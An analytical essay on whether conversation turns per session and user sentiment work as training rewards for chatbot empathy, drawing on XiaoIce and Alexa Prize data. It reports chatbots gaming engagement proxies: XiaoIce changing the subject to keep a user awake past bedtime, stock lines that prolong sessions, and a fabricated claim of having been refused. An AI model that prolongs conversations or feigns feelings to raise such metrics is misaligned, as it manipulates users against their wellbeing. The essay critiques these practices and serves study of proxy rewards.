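# Conversation Length and User Sentiment as Chatbot Rewards, and Whether They Measure Empathy

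## What empathy means and what it is to reward a stand-in for it

A social chatbot is a program that people talk to for company, comfort or amusement. Its developers usually want it to be empathetic, so that it recognizes how the user feels and responds accordingly. Training requires a number, but nobody can measure empathy directly. Developers do have enormous numbers of recorded conversations, so they have used things they can count in those records as stand-ins for empathy.

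An engineer at a company with logs of several million chatbot conversations can count the turns in each one (a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply). She can also see where a session ended, usually because the user went silent for a set period, and run a classifier over the user's messages to estimate how happy they sound. The logs don't record empathy, so she picks a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it, and trains the chatbot to increase it. For example, *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) judged Microsoft's companion chatbot by its average number of turns per session.

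Is that a good proxy? It depends on what it stands in for, and psychologists have never settled that.

### The parts of empathy

*Empathy* (Cuff, Brown and colleagues, 2014) lists 43 definitions of the word without trying to be exhaustive. Most accounts combine some of the same components. Understanding means working out what another person thinks or feels. Sharing means feeling something like it oneself. Concern means wanting that person's situation to improve, and it often leads to help.

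People's ability to understand others' feelings doesn't always match their capacity to share them. Cuff and colleagues report that autistic people often have difficulty with understanding but an average capacity for sharing, and that psychopathic people show the opposite pattern. Understanding alone doesn't guarantee kindness either, since a psychopath who understands a victim's feelings can use them to manipulate the victim.

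Whether empathy includes concern is disputed. Cuff and colleagues assign concern to sympathy, which they describe as feeling *for* someone rather than *as* they do, and they leave helpful behaviour out of their definition of empathy. The 21 American chatbot users interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) defined empathy much more broadly. Between them, they named understanding, resonating, caring, expressing and helping. Helping included practical advice and, when appropriate, challenging a person's opinions. A user whom the chatbot has just contradicted may not sound happier, so rewarding user sentiment may discourage part of what people mean by empathy.

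Most of those interviewees thought that a chatbot cannot resonate or care, but they found its understanding, expressions of support and help meaningful. The sample is small and includes only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot, so it is better evidence of what users mean by "empathy" than of how common that meaning is.

### What a chatbot's text can show

A listener's empathy also has to reach the speaker, and it can be lost at several points. The psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard (1981), in *The empathy cycle*, described phases in which the listener resonates with what the speaker is going through, the listener conveys this, and the speaker takes it in. He expected "considerable slippage" between them. A therapist may feel empathy but decide that this is the wrong moment to speak, or may speak and have the client mishear. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in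 *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, found that their participants reported feeling empathy but systematically failed to express it.

For chatbots, it is useful to distinguish expressed empathy, text showing that the speaker has understood and responded to another person's feelings, from perceived empathy, how far the person addressed feels understood and cared for. Barrett-Lennard (1993), in *The Phases and Focus of Empathy*, holds expression to a stricter standard, under which a listener who mirrors someone's words in a concerned manner but has no inner response has not expressed empathy. By that standard, a chatbot that feels nothing never expresses empathy. A developer working from logs can apply only the looser standard of judging expression from the text alone.

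A chatbot's text can show understanding fairly well. A reply can name the right feeling, pick up a detail from twenty messages earlier, or ask a question that makes sense only if the chatbot has followed the story. The text can also express concern, but the wording can't establish whether the chatbot has any. Sharing a user's feeling can appear only as a claim. When a user told XiaoIce that a woman had turned him down, it replied that "someone also refused me today", which was false.

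*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 641 and 500 participants, in which people rated relationship advice from a language model above human advice on understanding and motivation to help. Neither source had a consistent advantage on emotional empathy. Readers therefore attribute concern to a text whether a person or a language model wrote it.

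Some researchers consider this a mistake by the readers, because an AI has no feelings to share and no real wish to relieve anyone's suffering. Others say that what counts is whether the recipient feels comforted. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) sets out both positions. The second view is more convenient for a developer, but her logs still don't measure perceived empathy, because nobody asked the users how they felt.

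### How a reward changes a chatbot

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the rule that maps a conversation so far to a next reply. In a language model, this rule is a set of probabilities, where π(a | s) is the probability of producing reply *a* given conversation *s*. Each reply receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that replies with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. This process repeats, pushing the model to increase the reward.

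Suppose a user writes that her dog died this morning. Reply A offers sympathy and asks how long she had him. Reply B offers sympathy and tells her it would be reasonable to take the day off. The policy starts out choosing each half the time, and its reward is the number of further turns in the conversation. Users in her position average 12 more turns after A and 8 after B, so the expected reward is 10. A's average is 2 above that and B's is 2 below, so training shifts probability towards A. Once the policy picks A nine times in ten, the expected reward is 11.6. Training has raised the reward as intended, but the calculation never included how the woman felt, and B may have been what she needed.

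In symbols, training looks for the policy that maximises

J = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where rₜ is the reward at turn *t*, E is the average over possible conversations, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Set every rₜ to 1 for as long as the conversation lasts, with no discount (γ = 1), and J is simply the expected number of turns. Set rₜ to a classifier's score for the user's next message and the same machinery maximises cheerful wording. It may also maximise length by accident: if most messages get a positive score and the developer adds the scores up without averaging them, a longer conversation earns more even when nobody in it becomes any happier.

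Conversation length and user sentiment are both handcrafted rewards, meaning that a person wrote the formula. Such rewards suit games, where the goal is to win and the score records that. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the desired behaviour in conversation is hard to write as a formula, and that a poor formula can lead the system to optimise the proxy instead of what people intended.

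The usual alternative is a learned reward. People pick the better reply from each pair, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices and use its output as the reward. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how developers can repeat the process by collecting new human judgements of the updated chatbot's replies and using them to refine the reward model.

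A learned reward can capture qualities that no one knows how to write down, such as tact, but it is still a proxy. It predicts the approval of the people who compared the responses, who are often not the people in distress. Learning a reward from data also doesn't necessarily change what it measures. A developer can train a reward model to predict whether the user will send another message, and that model would reward continued chatting.

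### From empathy to a turn count

Turn counts are a proxy for empathy, and the case for using them rests on a chain of assumptions. An empathetic reply makes the user feel understood, a user who feels understood enjoys the conversation, and a user who enjoys the conversation keeps going or writes happier messages. Zhou and colleagues skip most of these steps. They define empathy as understanding or feeling what another person is experiencing, but then judge it by the user's enjoyment rather than the chatbot's understanding, proposing that if a person enjoys a machine's companionship, "we can call the machine 'empathetic'".

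Whether empathetic text makes readers feel understood may depend on who they think wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies to emotional situations of their own, some labelled as human and some as AI. People found the replies labelled as human more empathic and more supportive. Festor and colleagues found little sign of such a penalty for the AI label, but their participants were rating pieces of advice, so the penalty may apply mainly when the reader is the one in need. A uniform penalty would not affect a comparison between two versions of a chatbot. But Rubin and colleagues traced the effect mainly to replies that stressed emotional sharing and care, so two versions with different styles would lose different amounts.

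Feeling understood isn't always enjoyable, either. *Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) describes a client named Mark who arrived in a panic and told his therapist that he no longer knew himself. When she accurately reflected this back to him, he felt understood and moved from agitation into sadness, where he began to think productively about his life. A sentiment classifier would have given this exchange a low score.

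Enjoyment may not lead to more turns, since a contented user can say thank you and leave. Zhou and colleagues themselves note that skills that complete a task efficiently often shorten conversations in the short term, and that a bland "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen them.

Even if every step from empathy to a longer conversation holds, the developer has to infer empathy from a high number of turns. That inference is much weaker, because jokes, flirtation, cliffhangers and confusion also produce turns.

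Even when each stage is moderately correlated with the next, the first and last can be only weakly correlated. If each correlation is 0.5, the relationships are linear, and the stages are linked only through their neighbours, the correlation between empathy and the number of turns is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Differences in empathy would then account for less than 2% of the variation in turns. *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialog Responses* (2024) provides a rough check on the 0.5 figure for the middle of the chain. Outside raters judged four aspects of perceived empathy in customer conversations. Three of them had correlations with satisfaction between about 0.4 and 0.58, while the correlation for perceived sympathy was only about 0.1.

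### Testing a stand-in

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (2022) called the validity of existing measures of empathy in text questionable and added that psychologists' scales have similar problems. It is therefore fair to judge the number of turns and user sentiment against those scales, which do not set an especially high standard.

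One test is whether the signal agrees with other measures of empathy. If conversation length measures empathy, users should report feeling more understood in conversations with more turns. But behaviour can easily differ from reports. Wenger and colleagues had 152 people choose repeatedly between a reply from a human and a reply from an AI, both correctly labelled. They chose the human 57% of the time, yet rated the AI replies they received almost a full point higher on a seven-point scale. Someone who saw only the choices would have concluded that the human replies were more empathic. Even among measures of human empathy, Elliott and colleagues describe the correlations as generally weak, as one would expect from Barrett-Lennard's slippage.

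A measure of empathy should also stay the same when only something other than empathy changes. Suppose a developer adds a question to the end of every reply without changing how well the chatbot understands the user. If the turn count rises, it was measuring something other than empathy. Client ratings of therapists have a similar weakness. In an early review of more than 20 studies that Elliott and colleagues cite, ratings of empathy correlated 0.62 on average with ratings of the therapist's genuineness and 0.53 with ratings of the therapist's positive regard. Clients' empathy ratings seem to reflect in part whether they think they have a good therapist.

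The most important test of a signal is whether it predicts benefit to the user, which has to be measured outside the conversation. Measures of empathy in human therapists do reasonably well on this test. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between therapist empathy and how clients fared, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. This doesn't establish that empathy caused the improvement, because clients who are getting better may think more warmly of their therapists.

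How strongly empathy correlates with outcome also depends on who rates it. In the 2011 analysis, clients' ratings of empathy correlated 0.32 with outcome, observers' ratings 0.25 and therapists' ratings of themselves 0.20. Tests of how accurately therapists could predict their clients' answers correlated only 0.08 with outcome, which was not distinguishable from zero.

Therapy researchers have tested something close to a countable proxy for empathy. Its most recognisable verbal sign is the empathic reflection, in which the therapist says back what the client seems to mean, and a researcher can mark it present or absent in a transcript. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) found virtually no relation across 43 samples between these remarks and the success of the therapy. Empathy as clients perceive it, however, does predict benefit.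 With chatbots, heavy use may even be associated with harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, through reduced contact with other people.

Even if turn counts passed all these tests on last year's logs, the engineer would have validated them only for last year's chatbot. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training on turn counts produces a different chatbot, whose conversations may run long for different reasons, so she has to run the tests again on the new chatbot.

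## Counting conversation turns per session

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014. Its designers gave it the persona of a reliable, sympathetic and affectionate 18-year-old girl, and hoped that users would form long-term emotional connections with it. According to Zhou and colleagues, it attracted more than 660 million subscribed users in five countries. They call its average number of turns per session "conversation-turns per session" (CPS).

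Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, proposed CPS as the success metric for social chatbots in general. These chatbots have no task to complete, so developers can't score them on task success. Shum, He and Li expected several turns from a customer service or travel system and more than ten from a social chatbot, which should keep users "continuously engaged if possible". On this view, a larger CPS is always better, and the definition sets no point at which a conversation is long enough.

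### From a metric to a reward

Zhou and colleagues describe chatting as a two-level decision process. At the top level, the chatbot uses the conversation so far to choose a skill, such as general chat, commenting on a photo, comforting the user or booking a ticket. XiaoIce had about 230 skills. The chosen skill then picks the reply, and usually keeps control for several turns before the top level chooses again. The goal at both levels is to maximise expected CPS.

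With a reward of 1 for every turn, the value of choosing skill *o* in conversation *s* is

Q(s, o) = E[ k + V(s′) ]

where k is the number of turns the skill will last and V(s′) is the number of turns that will follow it. Suppose a user mentions a concert. Booking the ticket takes 3 turns and users then stay for another 4, so it is worth 7. Chatting about the singer lasts 10 turns with 2 more to follow, so it is worth 12. A chatbot that maximised the length of this session would talk about the singer and leave the ticket unbooked.

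The formulation guided XiaoIce's design, but the team built the system by trial and error rather than having it learn its behaviour from such an equation. Classifiers and keyword rules chose the skill, so a photo triggered the photo skill and a very negative message could trigger the comforting skill. Engineers wrote most of the skills' policies by hand. To evaluate a new component, they ran an A/B test, giving it to some users and not to others, and compared expected CPS and the number of active users. People therefore did most of the optimising. This is slower than reinforcement learning, and an engineer can notice something odd and stop, but it also favours longer sessions, because the team keeps components that lengthen them.

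### The defence from the long run

In a single session, a chatbot that books a ticket quickly can score lower on CPS than one that keeps asking what the user means. Zhou and colleagues optimise for long-term engagement instead, so they average CPS over the conversations of millions of active users, typically for one to six months. They argue that the effect reverses over months, because few people will want to talk again to a chatbot that keeps asking what they mean, while quick booking earns their trust.

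This may well be right about people, but CPS counts only the sessions that take place, so it doesn't reflect the sessions lost when a user leaves for good. Suppose 1,000 people try each of two versions of a chatbot over six months. With the first version, everyone has ten sessions of 20 turns. The second pesters people with questions, which stretches sessions to 25 turns, but 800 people quit after one session and only 200 have ten. The second version has a higher CPS (25 versus 20) but far fewer turns per person (70 versus 200).

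Averaging over a longer period doesn't fix this. The team also tracked the number of active users, which would reveal the loss, but the defence credits the averaging with revealing it. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022), a textbook, notes that in information systems turns per session usually indicate short-term engagement, while sessions per user indicate long-term engagement.

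The team did not always wait for months, and reported a gain of 0.5 turns in two weeks when they tested new ways of generating candidate replies. XiaoIce also used prompts similar to those its designers warn about. If it found no valid reply, it used a stock line such as "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?" Zhou and colleagues prefer these lines to "I don't know" because they keep the conversation going.

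### Twenty-three turns

XiaoIce's conversation turns per session (CPS) were 5 in 2014 and 23 from 2016 to 2018. Zhou and colleagues compare the later score with 9 for conversations between humans and 14.6 for the chatbots in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams. They call XiaoIce's score substantially better than both.

The comparison with humans should have raised doubts about what CPS measures. If it measured empathy, or even good company, XiaoIce would be more than twice as good at it as the people its users know. A more ordinary explanation is that people have jobs and need sleep, while XiaoIce is always available. In one of the published conversations, a user remarks that it always responds in seconds. The Alexa figure comes from a different setting, where people talked aloud to a device, were randomly assigned one of several student-built bots, and said "stop"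 to end the conversation. Comparing it with XiaoIce's figure also assumes that Amazon and Microsoft counted turns in the same way.

A few long sessions can also produce an average of 23 turns when most sessions are much shorter. For example, sessions of 4, 6 and 59 turns average 23, though two of the three users left within six turns. A developer who stretched the longest session to 89 turns would raise the average to 33 without doing anything for the other two users.

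Chatbot conversation lengths tend to have this lopsided distribution. *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling* (2019), a large study of one Alexa Prize bot, reports that the median conversation lasted 144 seconds and the mean 219. *Athena 2.0* (2021), which describes a later competitor, notes that users often start these bots by accident, producing many conversations of one or two turns. Amazon's team mostly reported medians and 90th percentiles for duration, which are much more informative. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) gives a median of 1 minute 53 seconds and a 90th percentile of 8 minutes 8 seconds for the finalists of the first competition.

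XiaoIce's longest recorded session lasted 7,151 turns. Averaging that session with 999 sessions of 16 turns each gives about 23 turns. A single record session has almost no effect on an average across millions of users, but a small minority of very heavy users would still raise it.

CPS also depends on where one session stops and the next begins. XiaoIce's team used a 30-minute timeout. If that means a session ends after 30 minutes of silence, two chats of 20 turns each count as one session of 40 turns when they are 25 minutes apart, but as two sessions of 20 when they are 35 minutes apart, even if the messages are identical. A limit on silence also lets a session run all day. The record session of 7,151 turns, XiaoIce's best conversation by CPS, would take about 20 hours at ten seconds a turn, so it could not have happened under a 30-minute limit on total talking time. Such a limit would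 protect users from sessions that long, but it would also lower CPS.

### How XiaoIce's designers labelled empathy

Zhou and colleagues built something close to their enjoyment-based view of empathy into the training data. For ordinary chat, XiaoIce ranked candidate replies with a model trained on replies that people had scored by hand from 0 to 2. A 0 means the reply is unempathetic or not very relevant, and likely to end the conversation. A 2 means it is empathetic, fits XiaoIce's persona, delights the user and is likely to drive the conversation. The scale has no score for a kind reply that lets the conversation end, or for an unkind one that prolongs it. In one published example, a user has a stomach ache. Asking whether she has been drinking hot water scores 1, and telling her to come and talk to XiaoIce as a distraction scores 2.

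The team scored comments on photos without a human judge. They trained this skill on 28 million images with six comments each, and computed the scores from how often users in XiaoIce's logs had followed up on a comment. Randomly chosen comments scored zero. The top score was still described as "empathetic". One comment with that score responds to a picture of somebody pretending to prop up the Leaning Tower of Pisa by offering to help hold it. The joke is decent and shows that the chatbot has recognised the pose, but it does not show whether the chatbot understands how the tourist feels.

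In an A/B test, the photo skill doubled expected conversation turns per session (CPS) in conversations that contained images. The skill had been trained on comments that users followed up on, so the result shows that the training worked. It isn't evidence that empathy lengthens conversations, because nobody measured empathy separately.

### Changing the subject at bedtime

XiaoIce's topic manager decides when to change the subject and what to suggest instead. It changes the subject when XiaoIce has little to say about the current topic, or when the user seems bored and sends replies like "OK" or "I see". In a one-month A/B test, it added 0.5 turns to the CPS of ordinary chat.

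Zhou and colleagues give the example of a conversation with a man who is nervous about a singing competition. XiaoIce tells him that a good sleep will help, and at turn 10 he says he is going to bed. XiaoIce tells him to go ahead, but adds that it will dream about its idol, a pop singer. He asks about the singer, XiaoIce brings up a song, and the conversation continues to turn 19. According to the paper, XiaoIce detected that he was about to leave and switched to a new topic.

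He seems to have liked the song, which he called touching, so he may have enjoyed the extra nine turns. But he stayed up for them just after agreeing with XiaoIce that he needed sleep, and under a turn count this is a gain.

A second published conversation is harder to judge. A woman whose relationship has recently ended writes to XiaoIce while waiting for a late train. She says good night in her first message, and XiaoIce answers that it isn't sleepy yet. She says goodbye at turn 4 and good night at turn 7, mentions bed again at turn 14, and finally leaves at turn 34. She talks about loneliness and the kind of partner she wants. XiaoIce suggests bed itself at one point, and she sometimes carries on of her own accord. Zhou and colleagues present this as human-like empathy that helped her regain her confidence. It could be that, or she could have been tired and found it hard to get away, and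 the count of 34 turns doesn't distinguish between the two. Researchers have since studied how companion apps reply to goodbyes.

### The empathy module

XiaoIce's designers also came close to directly testing whether empathy affects CPS when they released a new empathetic computing module in July 2018. The module rewrites the user's message so that it makes sense on its own, and classifies the user's topic, intent, opinion and emotion. It then specifies what kind of reply would suit the user and XiaoIce's persona. If turn counts track empathy, this module should have raised them.

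Zhou and colleagues tested the module on users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, and saw no significant change in conversation turns per session (CPS). But the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, and they take this as confirmation that the module works.

The tenfold rise compares the number of active users before and after, and that total can grow for many reasons, including promotion, other new features and news coverage. In an A/B test, the experimenters decide how many users get each version, so the evidence would be a difference between the groups, such as in the share still active after three months. "Active" is also ambiguous, because elsewhere in the paper it means subscribed, and a person can subscribe after hearing about a chatbot from a friend, before it has had any chance to understand her.

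But if the module did bring in all those users, then empathy attracts people without making their sessions longer, and CPS is a poor measure of it. If the module had nothing to do with the growth, it may not have made XiaoIce noticeably more empathetic, and the flat CPS is little evidence about the metric either way. It is also possible that many new users had short sessions, which hid an increase among existing users. Asking users in both groups whether they felt understood would have helped considerably in distinguishing these cases.

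Still, the component that changes the subject measurably increased the number of turns, while the component designed for empathy did not. We would expect the opposite if CPS measured empathy.

### The designers' own reservations

In their closing discussion, Zhou and colleagues argue that the most reliable way to evaluate a social chatbot is to release it and track ratings, active users and CPS over a long period. They are sceptical of automatic metrics, citing work showing that one learned metric, ADEM, could be fooled by reversing a reply's word order, and they warn about "gaming of the metric". They do not apply the same suspicion to CPS in that discussion, although a stock line or a well-timed change of subject can also raise CPS.

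The ethical rules of XiaoIce's designers are harder to reconcile with CPS. The designers ask whether a user should stay in control if she is cutting herself off from the world by talking only to XiaoIce, and they worry that its impossibly perfect personality could make people addicted. If someone has been talking for so long that it may harm her health, XiaoIce may force her to take a break, and if she starts something at 2 a.m. that could last for hours, it can suggest that she go to bed. These rules are sensible, but each one lowers CPS when it takes effect. The designers evidently believe that some turns are bad for the user, but CPS counts those turns like any others, so rules outside the metric have to protect her.

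They also concede, in a remark about future work, that they could have used reinforcement learning to optimise XiaoIce's parts together if they could "effectively model users' intrinsic rewards", meaning whatever makes people want to talk. CPS counts conversation turns but doesn't measure why people talk.

### Length and ratings in the Alexa Prize

Finding out whether longer conversations are better requires a second measurement from the same users. The Alexa Prize provided one. Amazon challenged university teams to build "socialbots" that could hold an engaging conversation for 20 minutes. Anyone in the United States with an Alexa device could ask to chat, and Amazon connected them to one of the bots. Afterwards it asked them how they felt, on a scale of one to five stars, about speaking with that socialbot again. The question wasn't about empathy, but it provided a measure separate from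 the number of turns.

Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) compared the bots of the first competition in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* and found that bots with longer median conversations had higher average ratings, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation was 0.82 for people who had spoken to the same bot at least twice, and 0.77 for a panel of more than 2,000 users Amazon had recruited specifically to rate engagement. *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (2018) found a weaker relation, a rank correlation of 0.575, between average conversation length and ratings across 15 socialbots over one month. These numbers are imprecise because there were so few bots. For a sample of 15, the 95% interval around 0.81 runs from about 0.51 to 0.93.

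Ram and colleagues combined duration with other measures, including error rates and the range of topics, and reported a correlation of 0.66 between the combination and user ratings. For the 2018 competition, *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) reports that median duration grew by 92%, the number of turns by 54% (to 14.6, the figure XiaoIce's designers quote), and ratings by 14%.

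The relation between length and rating nearly disappears among individual conversations. For the bot in *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling*, the two had a correlation of 0.18, so length accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) found no such relation in conversations from the 2017 competition. Venkatesh and colleagues trained a model to predict the ratings of 60,000 conversations from their wording, duration, number of turns and response times, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the real ratings.

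Both sets of results can be true. Averaging over thousands of conversations evens out chance events, such as a user who loved the bot but had to leave to cook dinner. The differences between bots remain, and in 2017 those were mostly differences in basic competence. Ram and colleagues report that between 21% and 29% of the bots' replies during the semifinals were incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. A bot that talks nonsense gets bad ratings and loses its users quickly, which is enough to make length and ratings correlate. The error rate correlated with average ratings at −0.88, slightly more strongly than duration did. Chatbots now rarely talk nonsense, so this source of the correlation largely disappears, and we can't tell from the old figures how much of the correlation would remain.

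The relevant correlation depends on how a developer uses conversation length. An A/B test compares the averages of two versions, so the correlations between bots are more relevant, and they offer some support for using CPS to catch a plainly broken version. Reinforcement learning rewards replies according to how long each individual conversation lasted, so the relevant correlation there is somewhere between zero and 0.18.

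The ratings were noisy, which can make a correlation look weaker than it is. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* mentions clearly bad dialogues with good ratings and the reverse, and fewer than half of the users left a rating. But even if only 30% of the variation in ratings reflected real differences in the conversations, correcting for the noise would raise the correlation from 0.18 to no more than about 0.33.

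Some researchers instead trusted length over ratings. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* adopted length as an alternative measure of quality after finding that longer conversations contained more turns with explicit praise from the user. But longer conversations have more turns in which users can give praise, so this would happen even if length had nothing to do with quality. *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (2021) reports models that explained 86% of the variation in the length of one bot's conversations but only 13.5% of the variation in its ratings, and suggests that length could therefore be the more reliable indicator of quality. However, length can be easier to predict than ratings without being a better measure of quality.

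The competition also produced evidence on changing the subject, the tactic that gained XiaoIce half a turn. Khatri and colleagues observed that many teams' bots moved quickly to barely related topics, and that this was associated with lower ratings. The switching may not have caused the low ratings, since the bots may have done it mainly when they had already lost track of the conversation. But *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* also found that a bot's ratings correlated more closely with its average number of turns on one topic than with the total length of its conversations.

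In 2017 some of the teams added games and quizzes to get longer conversations and higher ratings, and the average number of turns spiked twice. Khatri and colleagues report that Amazon told the teams to remove the games both times, and did not permit them in the 2018 competition.

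## Scoring the user's sentiment, laughter and words

A turn count gives "that helped, thank you" and "you're useless" the same score. The wording of a conversation contains much more information, and researchers have written many formulas that turn wording into a reward. An early set of these formulas scored only the chatbot's half of the conversation.

### Scoring the chatbot's own text

Chatbots in 2016 answered "I don't know" to all sorts of messages, because that reply was common in their training data and fits almost any of them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) wanted replies that would keep a conversation going. They defined a good reply as one that is easy to answer, adds something new and makes sense in context, and wrote a formula for each property.

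For ease of answering, they listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and had a language model estimate how likely each one was to come after the chatbot's reply *a*:

r₁ = −(1/|S|) Σ (1/Nₛ) log p(s | a)

The sum runs over the dull replies *s* in the list S, and Nₛ is the number of words in *s*. r₁ is about 0.7 if the model gives each word of a dull reply a probability of 0.5, and about 2.3 if it gives each word a probability of 0.1. The chatbot therefore gets a higher reward for saying things that people can respond to.

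The formula for new information compares two consecutive turns by the same speaker:

r₂ = −log cos(hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁)

Here hᵢ and hᵢ₊₁ are lists of numbers that represent the two turns, and cos is their similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A chatbot that repeats itself gets 0. r₂ grows without bound as the similarity approaches 0, and it is undefined when the similarity is negative. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) gives a version that first passes the similarity through a sigmoid, a function whose output is always between 0 and 1, which keeps r₂ between about 0.3 and 1.3.

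The third formula, for coherence, has two parts:

r₃ = (1/Nₐ) log p(a | q, p) + (1/N_q) log p_back(q | a)

The first part is high when the reply fits the previous two turns, *p* and *q*. The second is high when a model could guess *q* from the reply. "I don't know" scores low on the second part because it could follow almost anything.

The total reward is 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃. Coherence is included to stop the chatbot from earning a high score with an ungrammatical or irrelevant sentence.

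This reward doesn't measure the user's feelings, and its second term penalizes a chatbot for staying with someone's loss two turns in a row. Li and colleagues conceded that a handwritten formula can't cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that rewards from real people would be better. In *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents*, Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues (2018) thought it unclear whether the formula correlates with human judgements. Their alternative gave +1 for each genuine human reply in a conversation and −1 for each reply pasted in from a different one. This tests whether a reply belongs in the conversation, so a cold or hurtful reply can still score well.

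### Reading the user's reaction

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) point out that developers usually collect ratings at the end of a conversation to avoid interrupting it, while users' replies contain clues such as stance, sentiment and emotion throughout. These clues are implicit signals, meaning information about a user's reaction that comes from behaviour rather than a rating.

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) at MIT built a chatbot reward from a weighted sum of seven signals, most of which come from the user's side of the conversation.

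| Signal | How to compute it | Weight | Finding cited for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.5 if the chatbot's reply has a question word, plus 0.5 if it has a question mark | 0.157 | Asking questions is an important listening skill |
| Laughter | Number of times "ha" occurs in the user's message | 0.153 | Laughter builds affiliation and solidarity |
| Words elicited | Number of words in the user's message | 0.148 | Typing more is a sign of engagement |
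| Sentiment | Weighted sum of 64 emoji probabilities | 0.142 | Emotion helps create a sense of understanding |
| Sentiment transition | Whether the user's most positive message comes after the most negative one | 0.142 | The same finding |
| Similarity | Closeness in meaning of the user's message and the chatbot's reply | 0.138 | Paraphrasing helps conversation, and matching styles predict whether relationships start and last |
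| Conversation length | γ^(N−n) × N for reply *n* in a conversation of length N | 0.120 | Longer conversations are a sign of engagement |

The sentiment score relies on DeepMoji, a classifier described in *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations* (Felbo, Mislove and colleagues, 2017). It was trained on about 1.2 billion English tweets to predict which of 64 common emojis each tweet had contained. The emojis served as labels, so nobody had to label the data by hand. On a test with equal numbers of each emoji, DeepMoji's first guess was right 17% of the time and its top five guesses included the right emoji 44% of the time, compared with 1.6% and 7.8% for random guessing. Several emojis often suit the same tweet, so the 17% figure understates how well the classifier works.

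For each user message, DeepMoji produces a probability pₖ for each emoji. Jaques and colleagues gave every emoji a weight wₖ, positive for cheerful ones and negative for unhappy ones, and added up the products:

sentiment = Σ wₖpₖ

If DeepMoji gives a message 0.7 for a smiling emoji with weight 1 and 0.3 for a crying emoji with weight −1, the message's sentiment is 0.4. The researchers chose the weights by hand after watching how DeepMoji handled real chats.

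The cited findings are weaker support than the table suggests. The research on emotion and understanding is about what a good listener does, while the reward measures how cheerful the speaker sounds afterwards. One of the two sources for conversation length, the XiaoIce paper, adopted the turn count without checking it against a separate measure of empathy. Jaques and colleagues also acknowledge that they would have liked a chatbot that adapts its style to the user, but chatbots of the time struggled even to stay on topic, so their similarity signal rewards staying on topic instead. A chatbot can do that by parroting the user. Even skilled paraphrasing may do little by itself, since Elliott and colleagues found virtually no relation between therapists' reflections and the success of therapy.

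Some of the formulas also give odd results. "I'm here when you need me" earns half the credit for a question because it contains "when". The word count rises when a user has to explain everything again because the chatbot misunderstood. With the discount that Jaques and colleagues used elsewhere in training, γ = 0.5, the length formula gives most of the credit for a long conversation to the replies just before the user left. In a ten-turn conversation, the ninth reply earns 0.5 × 10 = 5, while the second earns about 0.04.

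In a follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) checked the signals against users' votes. Their chat page had buttons for voting individual replies up or down, and they compared 30 candidate signals between upvoted and downvoted replies. Among the signals that came purely from the user's messages, only sentiment and laughter were higher for upvoted replies. Conversation length was not, and they dropped it, along with words elicited and the sentiment transition.

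The revised reward gives a weight of 0.10 each to the user's sentiment, the user's laughter, the chatbot's questions and the chatbot's own sentiment. It gives 0.15 each to two measures of similarity between the user's words and the chatbot's, and 0.15 each to two measures that penalise the chatbot for repeating words within a reply or across the conversation. The nominal weight of the user's reactions fell from 70% of the reward to 20%.

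Using votes to choose signals was better than choosing them by intuition. But a vote records whether someone liked a reply, so the test selects signals of approval. Users also rarely voted.

### Predicting the reaction

All of these signals require a user to have responded. In *Generating Empathetic Responses by Looking Ahead the User's Sentiment*, Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019) used a predicted reaction instead. A model estimates how the user would feel after reading the chatbot's reply, and the reward is higher if the model predicts that the reply will improve the user's sentiment. They present this as a new perspective on empathy, because earlier systems considered the user's current emotion but not how the user would feel about the answer. Developers can use the method to score millions of replies that no user has received, but, as Jaques and colleagues note, the chatbot never learns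 from a real user's reaction.

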